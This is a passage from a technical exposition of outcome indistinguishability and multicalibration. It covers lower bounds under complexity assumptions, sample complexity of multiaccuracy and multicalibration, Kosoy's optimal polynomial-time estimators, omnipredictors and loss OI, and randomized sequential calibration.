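None of these bounds on the size of a passing predictor depends on how hard Nature's p* is to compute, because the proof uses only the fact that p*(x) lies between 0 and 1. The bounds grow with a larger class of tests, more access to the predictor or a smaller tolerance ε. The last bound, for code access, is doubly exponential in 1/ε², so even at a modest tolerance such as 0.1 it is far beyond any practical size.

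### Why queries are expensive

Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, Dwork and colleagues prove that there are fast distinguishers only a very slow predictor can pass, so a better algorithm could not remove all of the growth caused by queries.

The proof divides the cases into m equally likely parts. In part j, the outcome is the answer to a yes-or-no question, and the questions get harder as j increases. Distinguisher A_j examines only the cases in part j and accepts when the outcome is the correct answer. Real outcomes are always correct, so if a predictor passes every distinguisher's test, its simulated outcomes must nearly always be correct too.

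A_1 can compute the answers in part 1 by itself. For the later parts, the questions are chosen so that anyone who can answer those in part j − 1 can quickly answer those in part j, and A_j gets the part j − 1 answers by querying the predictor. A predictor that passes A_1 must be right on part 1, so A_2 can use its part 1 answers to check part 2, A_3 can then use its part 2 answers to check part 3, and so on. Each distinguisher does little computation, but a predictor that passes all of them must be able to answer the hardest questions.

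Counting cliques provides such a chain. A clique is a set of people in a network who all know each other. To count the cliques of size k, we count the cliques of size k − 1 among each person's acquaintances, add up the results and divide by k. For example, in a network of four people who all know each other, each person's three acquaintances form three pairs. The total is 12, and dividing by 3 gives 4, the correct number of three-person cliques. In a network of n people, counting the cliques of size k therefore takes only n counts of cliques of size k − 1.

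Outcomes must be 0 or 1, so Dwork and colleagues use a single bit derived from the clique count. A predictor that passes a distinguisher is guaranteed to be correct only for most random cases (at least 94% in the proof), and A_j might query the others. To handle wrong answers, A_j uses an earlier method by Goldreich and Rothblum, which finds the clique count for any network from the counts for a few random networks, even if a constant fraction of those counts are wrong. A_j runs this method several times and takes the majority answer.

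The best known methods for counting cliques of size k take time n raised to a power proportional to k. Suppose no method is substantially faster. Then there are distinguishers that run in time about n³, and any predictor that keeps all their advantages below the tolerance ε = 1/(100k) must take nearly as long as counting the cliques. The exponent in the predictor's running time therefore grows in proportion to 1/ε. The upper bound has 1/ε² in the exponent, so a gap remains, but some exponential dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable if the assumption is true.

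A second result needs only the weaker assumption that BPP ≠ PSPACE, which means that some problems solvable with polynomial memory have no polynomial-time randomized algorithm. Under this assumption, there is a world in which no polynomial-time predictor passes a certain collection of polynomial-time distinguishers that make queries. But the result is weaker in two ways, because the tolerance has to shrink as the cases get longer, and computing Nature's outcomes may take exponential time.

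Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores used in courts should at least be able to query the program that produces the scores, because they can then run much stronger tests with the same computing budget than they could on a record of past predictions.

### Predictors that pass larger distinguishers

At the lower two levels of access, the construction produces a predictor larger than the distinguishers it passes. Trevisan and colleagues showed that a predictor cannot in general be much smaller than the distinguishers. For every size s, there is a function g such that every predictor of size s fails against some moderately larger distinguisher. They choose g from a family of functions that circuits of size s cannot approximate but somewhat larger circuits can compute exactly. The distinguisher computes g and checks whether the outcome matches it.

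Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, prove that for every g there is a predictor that passes distinguishers far larger than itself. If the predictor has size s, the distinguishers may have size s¹⁰⁰, or any other fixed power of s. This does not contradict the result of Trevisan and colleagues, because they fix s first and then choose g to defeat predictors of that size, whereas Dwork and Tankala fix g first and let s depend on it.

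A suitable size must exist by the audit-and-update argument. Suppose each audit uses distinguishers of size s¹⁰⁰, where s is the current size of the predictor. If a distinguisher succeeds, the update makes the predictor larger, and the next audit uses larger distinguishers. But every update lowers the squared loss by at least a fixed amount, so the predictor must pass one of the first few audits, against distinguishers much larger than itself. Dwork and Tankala point out that the result was implicit in the earlier theorem on code access, and they give a new proof with techniques from graph theory.

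The size s can be enormous. For cases described by n bits, a tolerance of 1/10 and distinguishers of size s¹⁰⁰, Dwork and Tankala give an upper limit on s of n to the power 10³⁰⁰. This counts as polynomial in n, but no physical computer could hold a circuit of that size. The theorem is useful mainly as a step in other proofs. For example, *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* considers programs that test whether an unknown yes-or-no function has some property by looking at a few random examples. The paper uses supersimulators to show that, if a small program can do this, the property essentially depends only on the function's averages over a limited number of easily recognised groups.

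### How much data is needed

The algorithm as described uses each test's exact weighted error, but in practice it has to estimate the errors from a sample. For a finite class of distinguishers 𝒜, estimating all the advantages to within about ε takes on the order of log|𝒜|/ε² cases. The simplest approach uses a new sample in each round, because the predictor already depends on the old data. With about 1/ε² rounds, the total is roughly log|𝒜|/ε⁴ cases. Squaring the number of distinguishers only doubles this total.

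In *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) studied infinite classes of distinguishers that have no access to the predictor. They replaced log|𝒜| with the fat-shattering dimension of the class, which is roughly the largest number of cases on which the distinguishers can produce every pattern of high and low values. They also proved a matching lower bound, so when nothing is known about Nature, the amount of data needed depends only on the distinguishers.

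Prior knowledge about Nature can reduce the amount of data needed, but only if it concerns cases that the distinguishers examine. Hu and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is known to be 0 in one half of the population and could follow any pattern in the other half. Distinguishers that examine only the first half require no data. If a class contains every possible distinguisher for the second half, finding a predictor that passes them all is as hard as learning the true probabilities there.

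Multicalibration needs more data than multiaccuracy because the predictor has to be right for each group at each predicted value. If predictions are rounded to about 1/ε values, the function w in the definition can be +1 or −1 at each of them, which gives about 2^(1/ε) functions. The logarithm of this number is proportional to 1/ε, and substituting it for log|𝒜| in the rate log|𝒜|/ε² gives 1/ε³.

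*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, ignoring logarithmic factors, no method can improve on 1/ε³ cases for the averaged definition when the number of groups grows as a power of 1/ε. Calibration over the whole population takes only about 1/ε² cases, because a predictor can give everyone the overall outcome rate.

The first methods to need only about 1/ε³ cases produced randomized predictors, which may give two identical patients different probabilities. Until June 2026, the best methods for deterministic predictors needed about 1/ε⁶ cases. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives a method that produces a deterministic predictor from about 1/ε³ cases.

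A small example shows why flipping a randomized predictor's coins once and keeping the results isn't enough. Suppose two cases are equally common, and the first always has outcome 0 and the second always has outcome 1. The predictor gives the first case 1/3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise gives it 2/3. For the second case it does the reverse. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, because outcome 1 occurs in one third of the cases given 1/3 and two thirds of the cases given 2/3. But if each case's prediction is fixed at either 1/3 or 2/3, the average calibration error is at least 1/6.

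The problem arises only for common cases, because the errors from fixing the coins average out when every case is rare. A predictor could therefore estimate the outcome rate directly for common cases and fix the coins for rare ones, but Noarov and Roth calculate that a sharp division between the two would require a sample of about 1/ε⁵ cases. Instead, they compute a confidence interval for each case's outcome rate and require the randomized predictions to stay close to it, which limits the error from fixing the coins. The interval is narrow for cases that appear often in the data and runs from 0 to 1 for cases that never appear. The same method gives deterministic predictors that satisfy OI with sample access from about log|𝒜|/ε² cases, compared with log|𝒜|/ε⁴ for the simple approach.

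Lu, Noarov and Roth showed in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (November 2026) that calibrated multiaccuracy, which requires calibration only over the whole population, needs less data than multicalibration. Suppose a method learns scores from n cases and rounds them to m values. The error from limited data is about √(m/n). Rounding each score to the nearest value adds an error of about 1/m, and balancing the two errors gives n ≈ 1/ε³, as before. Lu and colleagues instead round each score up or down at random, so that its average does not change. If the values are suitably spaced, the calibration errors of neighbouring values largely cancel, leaving a rounding error of only about 1/m². Balancing the errors then gives n ≈ 1/ε^(5/2).

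This trick doesn't work for deterministic predictors, and Lu and colleagues prove that they need more data. The table compares the three standards when the number of tests is a fixed power of 1/ε. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, and the numbers in brackets are for ε = 0.01.

| Standard | Randomized predictor | Deterministic predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | 1/ε² (10,000) | 1/ε² (10,000) |
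| Calibrated multiaccuracy | 1/ε^(5/2) (100,000) | 1/ε^(8/3) (about 215,000) |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ (1,000,000) | 1/ε³ (1,000,000) |

### Auditing as a learning problem

Even if a small predictor would pass every test and there is enough data to identify it, there may be no fast way to find it. The slow step is the audit, which has to search the whole class of tests for one that the current predictor fails. Suppose each record has 100 binary features, and the outcome has probability 0.9 when an even number of the features in some unknown subset equal 1, and 0.1 otherwise. The class has one test for each subset. If the predictor starts at a constant 0.5, the test for the right subset would correct it in one round, and a few thousand records are enough to tell that test from the others. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰, so an auditor cannot try them all. Finding the right subset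 is known as learning parities with noise, and cryptographers assume that it cannot be done quickly.

In general, an audit searches the class for a function that correlates with the predictor's errors, y − p(x). This is a form of agnostic learning, since no function in the class is guaranteed to describe the errors exactly. Whenever some function in the class has at least a certain correlation with the data, a weak agnostic learner finds a function that has at least some smaller correlation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that if a class has an efficient weak agnostic learner that can detect small enough correlations, the audit-and-update algorithm produces a multicalibrated predictor efficiently.

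Conversely, Casacuberta and colleagues explain in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* that answering "yes" whenever a multicalibrated predictor's output is above 1/2 gives an agnostic learner for yes-or-no classification. Multicalibration is therefore hard for any class that is hard to learn agnostically.

Multiaccuracy may be less demanding. Casacuberta and colleagues give evidence that it does not by itself provide even a weak agnostic learner in the usual sense. The auditing learner still limits its accuracy. A learner that detects only correlations of at least α can guarantee multiaccuracy with tolerance α, but in general no method that relies on such a learner can achieve a tolerance below α/2.

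## Proofs comparing the standard with the lowest error in a class

Every correction in the audit-and-update algorithm lowers the squared loss, but passing tests and having a low loss are different standards. A predictor can pass every test in a class and have a higher loss than a constant, and a predictor with the lowest loss in a class can fail very simple tests. Passing the tests implies a low loss only if the predictor is also calibrated, and a predictor that minimizes the loss is guaranteed to pass the tests only if the minimum is taken over a richer hypothesis class.

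### From passing tests to low loss

In the two-feature example, the inverted predictor swaps the true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 but is still multiaccurate for every test on a single feature. Its expected squared loss is 0.73, of which 0.09 comes from the randomness of the outcomes and 0.64 comes from the predictions being 0.8 away from p*. The best rule that uses one feature predicts 0.5 for every case and has a loss of 0.25.

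Calibration removes this problem. Let c be a member of the class with values between 0 and 1, used as a rival predictor instead of as a test. Expanding its squared loss around p gives

E[(y − c)²] = E[(y − p)²] + E[(p − c)²] + 2E[p(y − p)] − 2E[c(y − p)].

If p is calibrated, the third term is close to 0, because it weights the errors by a function of the prediction. If p is multiaccurate, the last term is close to 0. When both expectations are at most τ in absolute value, the loss of p is at most 4τ above the loss of c. For the inverted predictor and the constant c = 0.5, the last term is 0 but the third is −0.64, so the constant's loss is 0.73 + 0.16 − 0.64 = 0.25, which is lower than the predictor's loss of 0.73.

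Yes-or-no classification needs a slightly different argument. If outcomes are simulated by drawing them from p, answering "yes" whenever p(x) is above 1/2 is right at least as often as any other rule. This rule's answer depends only on the prediction, so if p is calibrated, the rule is right about equally often on real and simulated outcomes. If p is also multiaccurate, the same holds for each rule in the class. No rule in the class can therefore be right much more often on real outcomes than the rule that answers "yes" above 1/2. Casacuberta and colleagues proved this in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, so calibrated multiaccuracy is enough for agnostic learning, without full multicalibration.

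### From low loss to passing tests

Conversely, suppose p has the lowest squared loss in some hypothesis class but fails a test with a weighted error of β. Correcting the failure would lower the loss by at least β². If the corrected predictor were also in the class, p would not have had the lowest loss. So p must pass every test whose correction keeps the predictor in the class. If p's loss is instead within ε of the lowest, p can fail such a test by at most √ε.

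Many natural classes do not contain the corrected predictors. Suppose the outcome has probability 0.9 when a and b are both 1, 0.7 when only a is 1, 0.3 when only b is 1, and 0.1 when neither is. The best rule that uses one feature predicts 0.8 when a = 1 and 0.2 when a = 0, with a loss of 0.16. It fails a test on b alone, because the average outcome when b = 1 is 0.6 and the average prediction is 0.5. Correcting this requires a rule that uses both features. The larger class of rules that add a function of a to a function of b contains p*, which is the best predictor in that class and has a loss of 0.15.

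Sums of this kind are enough for multiaccuracy, since adding a multiple of a single-feature test to a sum gives another sum (ignoring clipping), but not for multicalibration, whose corrections can be limited to cases with a particular prediction. In the earlier example, the predictor that gives 0.3 when a = 0 and 0.7 when a = 1 has the lowest loss of any sum, 0.21, and satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy but not multicalibration. Correcting its predictions of 0.3 when b = 1 would mean changing the predictions for only one combination of features, which no sum can do.

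Gopalan, Kim and Reingold give a similar example in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*. Four cases have probabilities 0, 1/4, 3/4 and 1, and the best linear predictor gives 1/8 to the first two and 7/8 to the other two. This predictor is calibrated and multiaccurate, but it is off by 1/8 on every case. Once the prediction is known, one feature shows whether it is too high or too low.

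A class that contained every correction would avoid these failures. Large neural networks may come close, since a slightly larger network can compute the corrected predictor. The class of all polynomial-time algorithms is a clearer example, because running two of them and combining their outputs also takes polynomial time.

### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

Kosoy worked out this case in 2016, a year before the first paper on multicalibration. The cases come in sizes k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with a probability distribution over the cases of each size, and f(x) is the correct answer for case x. For a yes-or-no question such as whether a number is prime, f(x) is 0 or 1. Kosoy compares two definitions of a good polynomial-time estimator P:

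- Least squared error: no polynomial-time estimator has an expected squared error that is lower than P's by more than ε(k), a quantity that shrinks at a chosen rate as k grows.
- Uncorrelated error: for every bounded polynomial-time test S, the expectation E[(P(x) − f(x)) S(x, P(x))] is at most of order ε(k) in size.

Since S can use both the case and the prediction, the second definition is close to OI with sample access for all polynomial-time distinguishers.

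Uncorrelated error implies least squared error at the same rate. By the expansion used for calibrated multiaccuracy, the squared error of P exceeds that of a rival Q by at most 2E[(P − Q)(P − f)]. This expectation is small because P − Q is a polynomial-time test, and the error of P is nearly uncorrelated with every such test.

The converse loses a square root. Suppose the squared error of P is within ε of the lowest possible, and S takes values between −1 and 1. Replacing P with P − tS changes the squared error by

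t²E[S²] − 2tE[(P − f)S].

This change cannot be below −ε, whether t is positive or negative. Setting |t| = √ε gives |E[(P − f)S]| ≤ √ε. An excess error of 0.0001 therefore guarantees correlations of at most 0.01 in absolute value. If the excess error falls faster than every inverse power of k, so does its square root, and the weakening of the bound from ε to √ε no longer matters.

This converse also needs a condition on "advice", a short string given to an algorithm that depends on the size k but not on the case. The best magnitude and sign of t may change with k in a way that no efficient program can compute, so the corrected estimator may have to receive them as advice. Rounding t to a power of two keeps the string short, and a length proportional to log k is always enough. The other direction, from uncorrelated error to least squared error, needs no advice.

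Kosoy also proved that these estimators are calibrated, with a weaker guarantee for smaller groups. If a group makes up a share α of the cases and its average estimate is off by g, shifting its estimates by g lowers the squared error by αg². If the excess error is at most ε, g is therefore at most about √(ε/α). For ε = 0.0001, this limit is 0.02 for a group with a quarter of the cases and 0.1 for a group with 1% of them. The group may consist of the cases whose estimates fall in some interval, or any other cases that a polynomial-time algorithm can pick out, again provided the algorithms may use enough advice.

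Some of the optimal estimators are very simple. One example uses a one-to-one function g that is easy to compute and hard to invert. Each case consists of g(x), for a random string of bits x, and a random selection of positions in the string. The question is whether x has an odd number of 1s in those positions. Only one x produces a given g(x), so the case determines the answer, but always answering 1/2 is still optimal because an efficient estimator that did noticeably better could be used to invert g.

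Other problems have no optimal estimator unless advice is allowed. Suppose that all cases of size k have the same answer, and that these answers are hard to compute as k varies. One bit of advice per size supplies the answer. Fixing that bit at 0 or at 1 gives two algorithms without advice, so an estimator that is optimal among algorithms without advice must also match algorithms with one bit of it. It would therefore have to be almost perfect, which is impossible because the answers are hard to compute.

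With logarithmic advice, every problem has an optimal estimator, for a lenient enough notion of ε(k), because the advice can contain the best short program. The advice is unnecessary if we can efficiently generate random cases together with unbiased estimates of their answers, because we can then run every short program on a sample for a limited time and keep the one with the lowest squared error.

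Any two optimal estimators for the same problem nearly agree on average. Multicalibrated predictors may not, as with p* and the constant 0.5 in the two-feature example. The difference between those two depends on both features, so no single-feature test can detect it. The difference between two polynomial-time estimators is itself a polynomial-time test, so if they disagreed by a lot, at least one would fail that test.

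The estimates also follow some of the ordinary rules of probability. If two events cannot both occur, adding their estimators with uncorrelated errors gives an estimator with uncorrelated errors for the event that either occurs. If M is not too rare, dividing an optimal estimate for "L and M" by one for M gives an optimal estimate for L among the cases where M holds, as with ordinary conditional probabilities. Kosoy's results thus provide a formal counterpart to the 22% chance that a licence plate is prime, although nobody has proved that 22% is the optimal estimate.

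### One predictor for many losses

So far the loss has been squared error or the number of wrong answers. In practice, people often decide how heavily to weigh each kind of mistake only after the predictor has been trained. Suppose half of a population has a 0.3 risk of some disease and the other half has a 0.1 risk. Treating a healthy person has a loss of 1, and failing to treat a sick one has a loss of 4. For someone with risk p, the expected loss is 1 − p with treatment and 4p without it, so treatment is better when p is above 0.2. That means treating only the first group.

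A yes-or-no rule trained for accuracy cannot support this decision. Most people in both groups are healthy, so the most accurate rule outputs "no" for everyone and does not distinguish the groups. A predictor that outputs 0.3 for one group and 0.1 for the other supports the right decision whatever a missed case costs. The table gives the average cost per person for three possible costs of a missed case, with the lowest in each row in bold.

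| Cost of a missed case | Treat when risk is above | Treat nobody | Treat the 0.3 group | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | **0.20** | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.80 | **0.55** | 0.80 |
| 12 | about 0.08 | 2.40 | 0.95 | **0.80** |

An omnipredictor is a single predictor that works for a whole family of losses in this way. Let ℓ(y, t) be the loss from taking action t when the outcome is y, and let k(v) be the action with the lowest expected loss when the outcome has probability v. In the example with a cost of 4, k(v) is to treat when v is above 0.2. For a family of losses and a class C of rules that assign an action to each case, p is an omnipredictor with tolerance ε if

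E[ℓ(y, k(p(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε for every loss ℓ in the family and every c in C.

Computing k takes no further data because k depends only on the loss. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) describes this as separating prediction from action, which is useful when the loss depends on something unknown during training, such as a market price.

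Nature's probabilities are an omnipredictor for every family of losses and every class of rules. Researchers showed in 2022 that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that satisfy mild bounds. The loss in the treatment example meets these conditions if t is the probability of treating a person, because it is then linear in t.

The proof first considers only the cases with the same prediction v. Among these, multicalibration makes c(x) nearly uncorrelated with the outcome, so the average action c recommends is about the same whether the outcome is 1 or 0. If the loss is convex, replacing varying actions with their average cannot raise the expected loss. A constant action therefore does about as well as c on these cases. Since about a fraction v of them have outcome 1, k(v) does at least about as well as any other constant action. Averaging over the values of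 v gives the result.

This argument does not require c to be the same rule for every v. Gopalan and colleagues therefore consider a stronger rival that can use a different rule from C, and even a different loss, for each predicted value. A predictor that does nearly as well as this rival is a swap omnipredictor. The predictor that gives 0.3 and 0.7 has the lowest squared loss of any sum of single-feature rules, but the rival's loss is lower. Where the prediction is 0.3, the rival predicts 0.5 if b = 0 and 0.1 if b = 1. Where the prediction is 0.7, it predicts 0.5 if b = 0 and 0.9 if b = 1. Each rule uses only b, but together they reproduce p* and lower the loss from 0.21 to 0.17.

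Gopalan and colleagues proved that three conditions are equivalent, up to at most a squaring of the tolerance:

- the predictor is swap multicalibrated for C;
- it is a swap omnipredictor for all convex losses that satisfy the mild bounds, with weighted sums of functions in C as the rival's rules;
- its squared loss is nearly as low as that of a rival who may choose a new weighted sum for each predicted value.

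The proof that the third condition implies the first again uses the β² drop in loss, this time separately at each predicted value. Low squared loss relative to a rival with this much freedom therefore does amount to multicalibration. Gopalan and colleagues note that the original multicalibration algorithm already produces swap multicalibrated predictors, so the stronger guarantee requires no new algorithm.

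### What an omnipredictor can get wrong

Gopalan and colleagues left open whether ordinary omniprediction, without the stronger rival, requires any kind of accuracy on groups. In October 2026, Casacuberta and colleagues proved in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that an omnipredictor can be wrong even about the overall rate of outcomes.

Their construction uses two features, a and b. The outcome is 1 exactly when a and b differ, and each rule in C uses only one of them. The constant predictor 0.5 is multicalibrated for C, so it is an omnipredictor for convex losses. A second predictor gives 1 when a and b differ and 0.5 otherwise. Casacuberta and colleagues show that, for any loss, moving a prediction closer to p*(x) cannot increase the expected loss of the best action based on it. The second predictor is therefore also an omnipredictor for convex losses, but its average prediction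 is 0.75, while only half of the cases have outcome 1.

The new predictor is also badly calibrated, since none of the cases where it predicts 0.5 have outcome 1. Omniprediction allows this because it only compares the predictor's losses with those of the rules in C, which do poorly here. The predictor's squared loss is 0.125, compared with 0.25 for the best rule in C, but it is still far from p*, whose loss is 0.

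The same thing happens for any class C that has a hard enough yes-or-no function, one that is nearly uncorrelated with every rule in C after we subtract 1/2 from it. If this function determines the outcomes, the constant prediction 1/2 is nearly multicalibrated but is off by 1/2 on every case. Either the cases where it is too high or those where it is too low make up at least half of all cases. If we predict 1/2 on that group and p* on the rest, we get an omnipredictor whose average prediction differs from the average outcome by at least 1/4. This omnipredictor is about as hard to compute as the function, so it may need more computing power than the rules in C.

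A stronger condition, loss OI, rules out such errors. It uses distinguishers that output a number instead of accepting or rejecting. For a loss ℓ and a rule c, the number is

ℓ(y, c(x)) − ℓ(y, k(p(x))),

which is the amount saved by acting on the prediction instead of following c. A predictor satisfies loss OI if, for every loss in the family and every c in C, the average saving is nearly the same on real and simulated outcomes. On simulated outcomes, p gives the true probabilities, so the average saving can't be negative. If it is nearly the same on real outcomes, it can't be far below zero there either, and so loss OI implies omniprediction.

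Loss OI also lets people estimate savings in advance. In the treatment example with a cost of 4, the predicted saving from treating only the 0.3 group instead of everyone is 0.25 per person. If the predictor satisfies loss OI, the real saving is close to 0.25. An omnipredictor guarantees only that treating everyone would not be noticeably cheaper.

The predictor with the wrong overall rate fails this condition when compared, under squared loss, with a rule that always forecasts 1. The rule's loss is 0.25 on simulated outcomes, three quarters of which are 1, and 0.5 on real outcomes, half of which are 1. The predictor's loss is 0.125 on both, so it improves on the rule by 0.125 on simulated outcomes and by 0.375 on real ones.

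Earlier work had shown that calibrated multiaccuracy, for tests derived from the losses and the rules, is sufficient for loss OI. Casacuberta and colleagues proved that it is also necessary, under the mild assumptions that C contains every constant action and that each loss has a neutral action. A neutral action gives the same loss whether the outcome is 0 or 1. For squared loss, forecasting 1/2 is neutral because the loss is always 0.25.

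The proof first compares the predictor with the neutral action, whose loss is the same on real and simulated outcomes. If the difference between their average losses is also nearly the same on both, then so is the predictor's own average loss. This is a form of calibration, because the actions depend only on the predictions. Comparing the predictor with any other rule c then shows that the average loss of c on real and simulated outcomes must also match, to within twice the original tolerance, which is a form of multiaccuracy.

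Multiaccuracy for C itself may not be enough, because the necessary tests also depend on the loss. Gopalan and colleagues discuss an example with three features, each −1 or 1, where the outcome is 1 when their product is 1 and 0 otherwise. The constant 1/2 is multicalibrated for tests on one feature at a time and is a swap omnipredictor. But if the loss is the fourth power of the difference between action and outcome, and c is the average of the three features, then the average loss of c is 4/9 lower on real outcomes than on simulated ones. This happens because expanding the fourth power gives a term with the cube of the action, and the cube of the average contains the product of the three features, which determines the outcome.

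The family of losses also determines how much calibration is needed, which affects how much data is needed. Full calibration requires a predictor to pass the test for every function w of its prediction, whereas loss OI requires this only for the functions that come from losses in the family. Casacuberta and colleagues note that this weaker calibration allows loss OI for proper losses to be reached with the optimal amount of data. When the rivals are linear rules and the losses come from a standard family that includes squared and logistic loss, Hu and colleagues' method needs about 1/ε² cases, compared with about 1/ε³ for multicalibration.

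For outcomes with k possible values instead of two, their method needs about 1/ε^(k+1) cases. With ten possible values and ε = 0.1, that is about 10¹¹ cases, ignoring constants. According to Hu and colleagues, any method that combines multiaccuracy with full calibration needs a number of cases that grows exponentially with k.

### Learning from many multiaccurate predictors

A predictor that is multiaccurate but not calibrated can have a high loss, though its predictions are sometimes easy to repair. For example, if we replace each prediction of the inverted predictor with the outcome rate among the cases that received it, we get p*. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which no repair of this kind works.

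Each case consists of n independent fair bits, and the outcome is the last bit. The test functions are symmetric, meaning they depend only on how many bits are 1. A predictor that copies the first bit passes all these tests exactly, because exchanging the first and last bits does not change the count. But since the bits are independent, the outcome is 1 in half of the cases whether the prediction is 0 or 1, so no way of adjusting these predictions can do better than guessing.

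The squared loss of this predictor is 0.5. The best symmetric predictor forecasts the fraction of the n bits that are 1, with a loss of 0.25(1 − 1/n). Suppose a method for finding multiaccurate predictors returns a different one each time we call it, copying the first bit, then the second, and so on. After t calls, the average of these predictors has a loss of 0.25(1 + 1/t). With 101 bits and 50 calls, this is 0.255, compared with about 0.248 for the best symmetric predictor. Averaging helps because the predictors' separate errors cancel, while everything the tests can detect is common to all of them.

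Averaging is not enough for yes-or-no classification. The best symmetric rule answers with the majority of the n bits. With 101 bits, it is right about 54% of the time, while no combination of the first 100 bits is right more than half the time. To match the majority rule, the method must return a predictor that uses the last bit, but it could keep returning copies of the other bits forever.

Casacuberta and colleagues solve this by making each call depend on the earlier results. They average the predictors returned so far, sort the cases into slices by this average, and ask for a new predictor that is multiaccurate within every slice. Suppose the average already gives equal weight to each of the first n − 1 bits. Within a slice, the number of 1s among those bits is fixed, so the total number of 1s determines the last bit. The last bit is then the only predictor that passes every symmetric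 test within each slice.

The available method may guarantee multiaccuracy only over the whole population, so the algorithm has to change the outcomes to focus on one slice. It keeps the real outcomes inside the slice and replaces the rest with outcomes simulated from the predictor that the previous call returned. Each new predictor must then resemble the previous one outside the slice. When we average the predictors from T such calls, the differences between successive predictors cancel there, leaving only terms from the first and last predictors and an error of at most about 1/T. Inside the slice, the average is accurate for the real outcomes.

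The proof that the final result is nearly as good as the best rule in the class starts with the sequence of predictions that the calls return for a single case x. A suitable action based on the average of the earlier predictions does almost as well against this sequence as the best fixed action chosen in hindsight, and so almost as well as c(x) for any rule c. This comparison treats the returned predictions as outcomes. Within each slice, no test in the class can distinguish those predictions from real outcomes, so the comparison also holds for real outcomes, with a small added error.

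For yes-or-no classification with tolerance ε, the algorithm takes about 1/ε² rounds. Each round uses about 1/ε slices, and each slice takes about 1/ε² calls, for a total of about 1/ε⁵ calls. Every call must return a multiaccurate predictor with tolerance about ε². In the other direction, the audit-and-update algorithm constructs a multiaccurate predictor with about 1/ε² calls to an agnostic learner. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the first algorithm makes 100,000 calls and the second makes 100.

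Both numbers are fixed powers of 1/ε, so when the distribution of cases is known, an efficient method for either task gives an efficient method for the other. The same approach produces swap multicalibrated predictors in about 1/ε³ rounds, compared with about 1/ε⁸ for first building an agnostic learner and then using it for multicalibration.

The earlier evidence that multiaccuracy is less demanding than agnostic learning concerned what can be extracted from a single multiaccurate predictor. These results show that a method that can find a multiaccurate predictor for any set of outcomes is as powerful as an agnostic learner. For the class with one test for each subset of 100 binary features, such a method could learn parities with noise. If that problem is as hard as cryptographers assume, no efficient method can achieve even multiaccuracy for this class on every set of outcomes.

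## Proofs about forecasting in sequence, and whether ignorance can pass

Until now, every case has come from one fixed distribution, so new cases are like the old ones used to build the predictor. A weather forecaster can't count on this, because the climate may change. In sequential forecasting, the forecaster sees some information x_t on day t, announces a probability p_t and then learns the outcome y_t. We assume nothing about how the outcomes arise. Calibration now applies to a long sequence of days instead of a population.

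Some algorithms achieve calibration, and even multicalibration, on every possible sequence of outcomes. Someone who knows nothing about the weather can run such an algorithm, so it is unclear what we can conclude when a forecaster passes these tests.

### A sequence that defeats any deterministic forecaster

If it rains exactly on the days when the forecast is below 0.5, every forecast is off by at least 0.5. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace this argument to Putnam in 1963 and to later comments by Dawid. They also describe it as a betting game. A sceptic can double their money every day by betting at the forecaster's odds, on rain when the forecast is below 0.5 and against it otherwise.

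This can happen even if the weather doesn't react to the forecasts. If the forecaster follows a deterministic rule, anyone who knows the rule can compute the forecasts in advance and write down the whole bad sequence before the first day.

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, applied similar reasoning to Bayesian forecasters, who start with a probability distribution over all weather sequences and update it each day. Dawid had proved in 1982 that such forecasters are certain they will be calibrated. He thought it doubtful but not impossible that some starting distribution would be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes showed that none is, because for any starting distribution there is a world in which the true chance of rain depends on the forecast and never equals it. For example, the chance might be 0.8 whenever the forecast is 0.3, and 0.3 whenever the forecast is 0.7.

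### Randomized forecasts

The bad sequence works only if its author can compute each forecast, so a forecaster can escape it by choosing forecasts partly at random. Suppose the forecaster flips a fair coin to choose between announcing 0.499 and 0.5. If the forecast is 0.499, the sceptic bets one unit on rain and gains y − 0.499. If it is 0.5, the sceptic bets one unit against rain and gains 0.5 − y. The average gain is only 0.0005 whether or not it rains.

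*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a randomized forecaster can achieve calibration on every sequence. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. The forecaster may announce only multiples of 1/k, and the forecaster's loss is the calibration error after a fixed number of days.

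If the opponent must first reveal a plan for choosing the weather, which may involve chance, the forecaster can calculate the chance of rain each day, given the weather so far, and round it to the nearest multiple of 1/k. Over enough days, this keeps the calibration error to about 1/k. By the min-max theorem, it doesn't matter which player reveals a plan first, so some random mixture of forecasting rules must do as well, on average, against every sequence.

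This proof gives no practical way to find the mixture. With ten days and eleven permitted forecasts, there are 11¹⁰²³ deterministic rules to mix. The 1998 paper also contains an explicit algorithm. According to Gopalan and Hu, the algorithm's total calibration error over T days grows no faster than T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the average error is at most 0.1 after a thousand days and 0.01 after a million. No algorithm can achieve √T growth for this measure of error, although it is possible for some newer measures of calibration.

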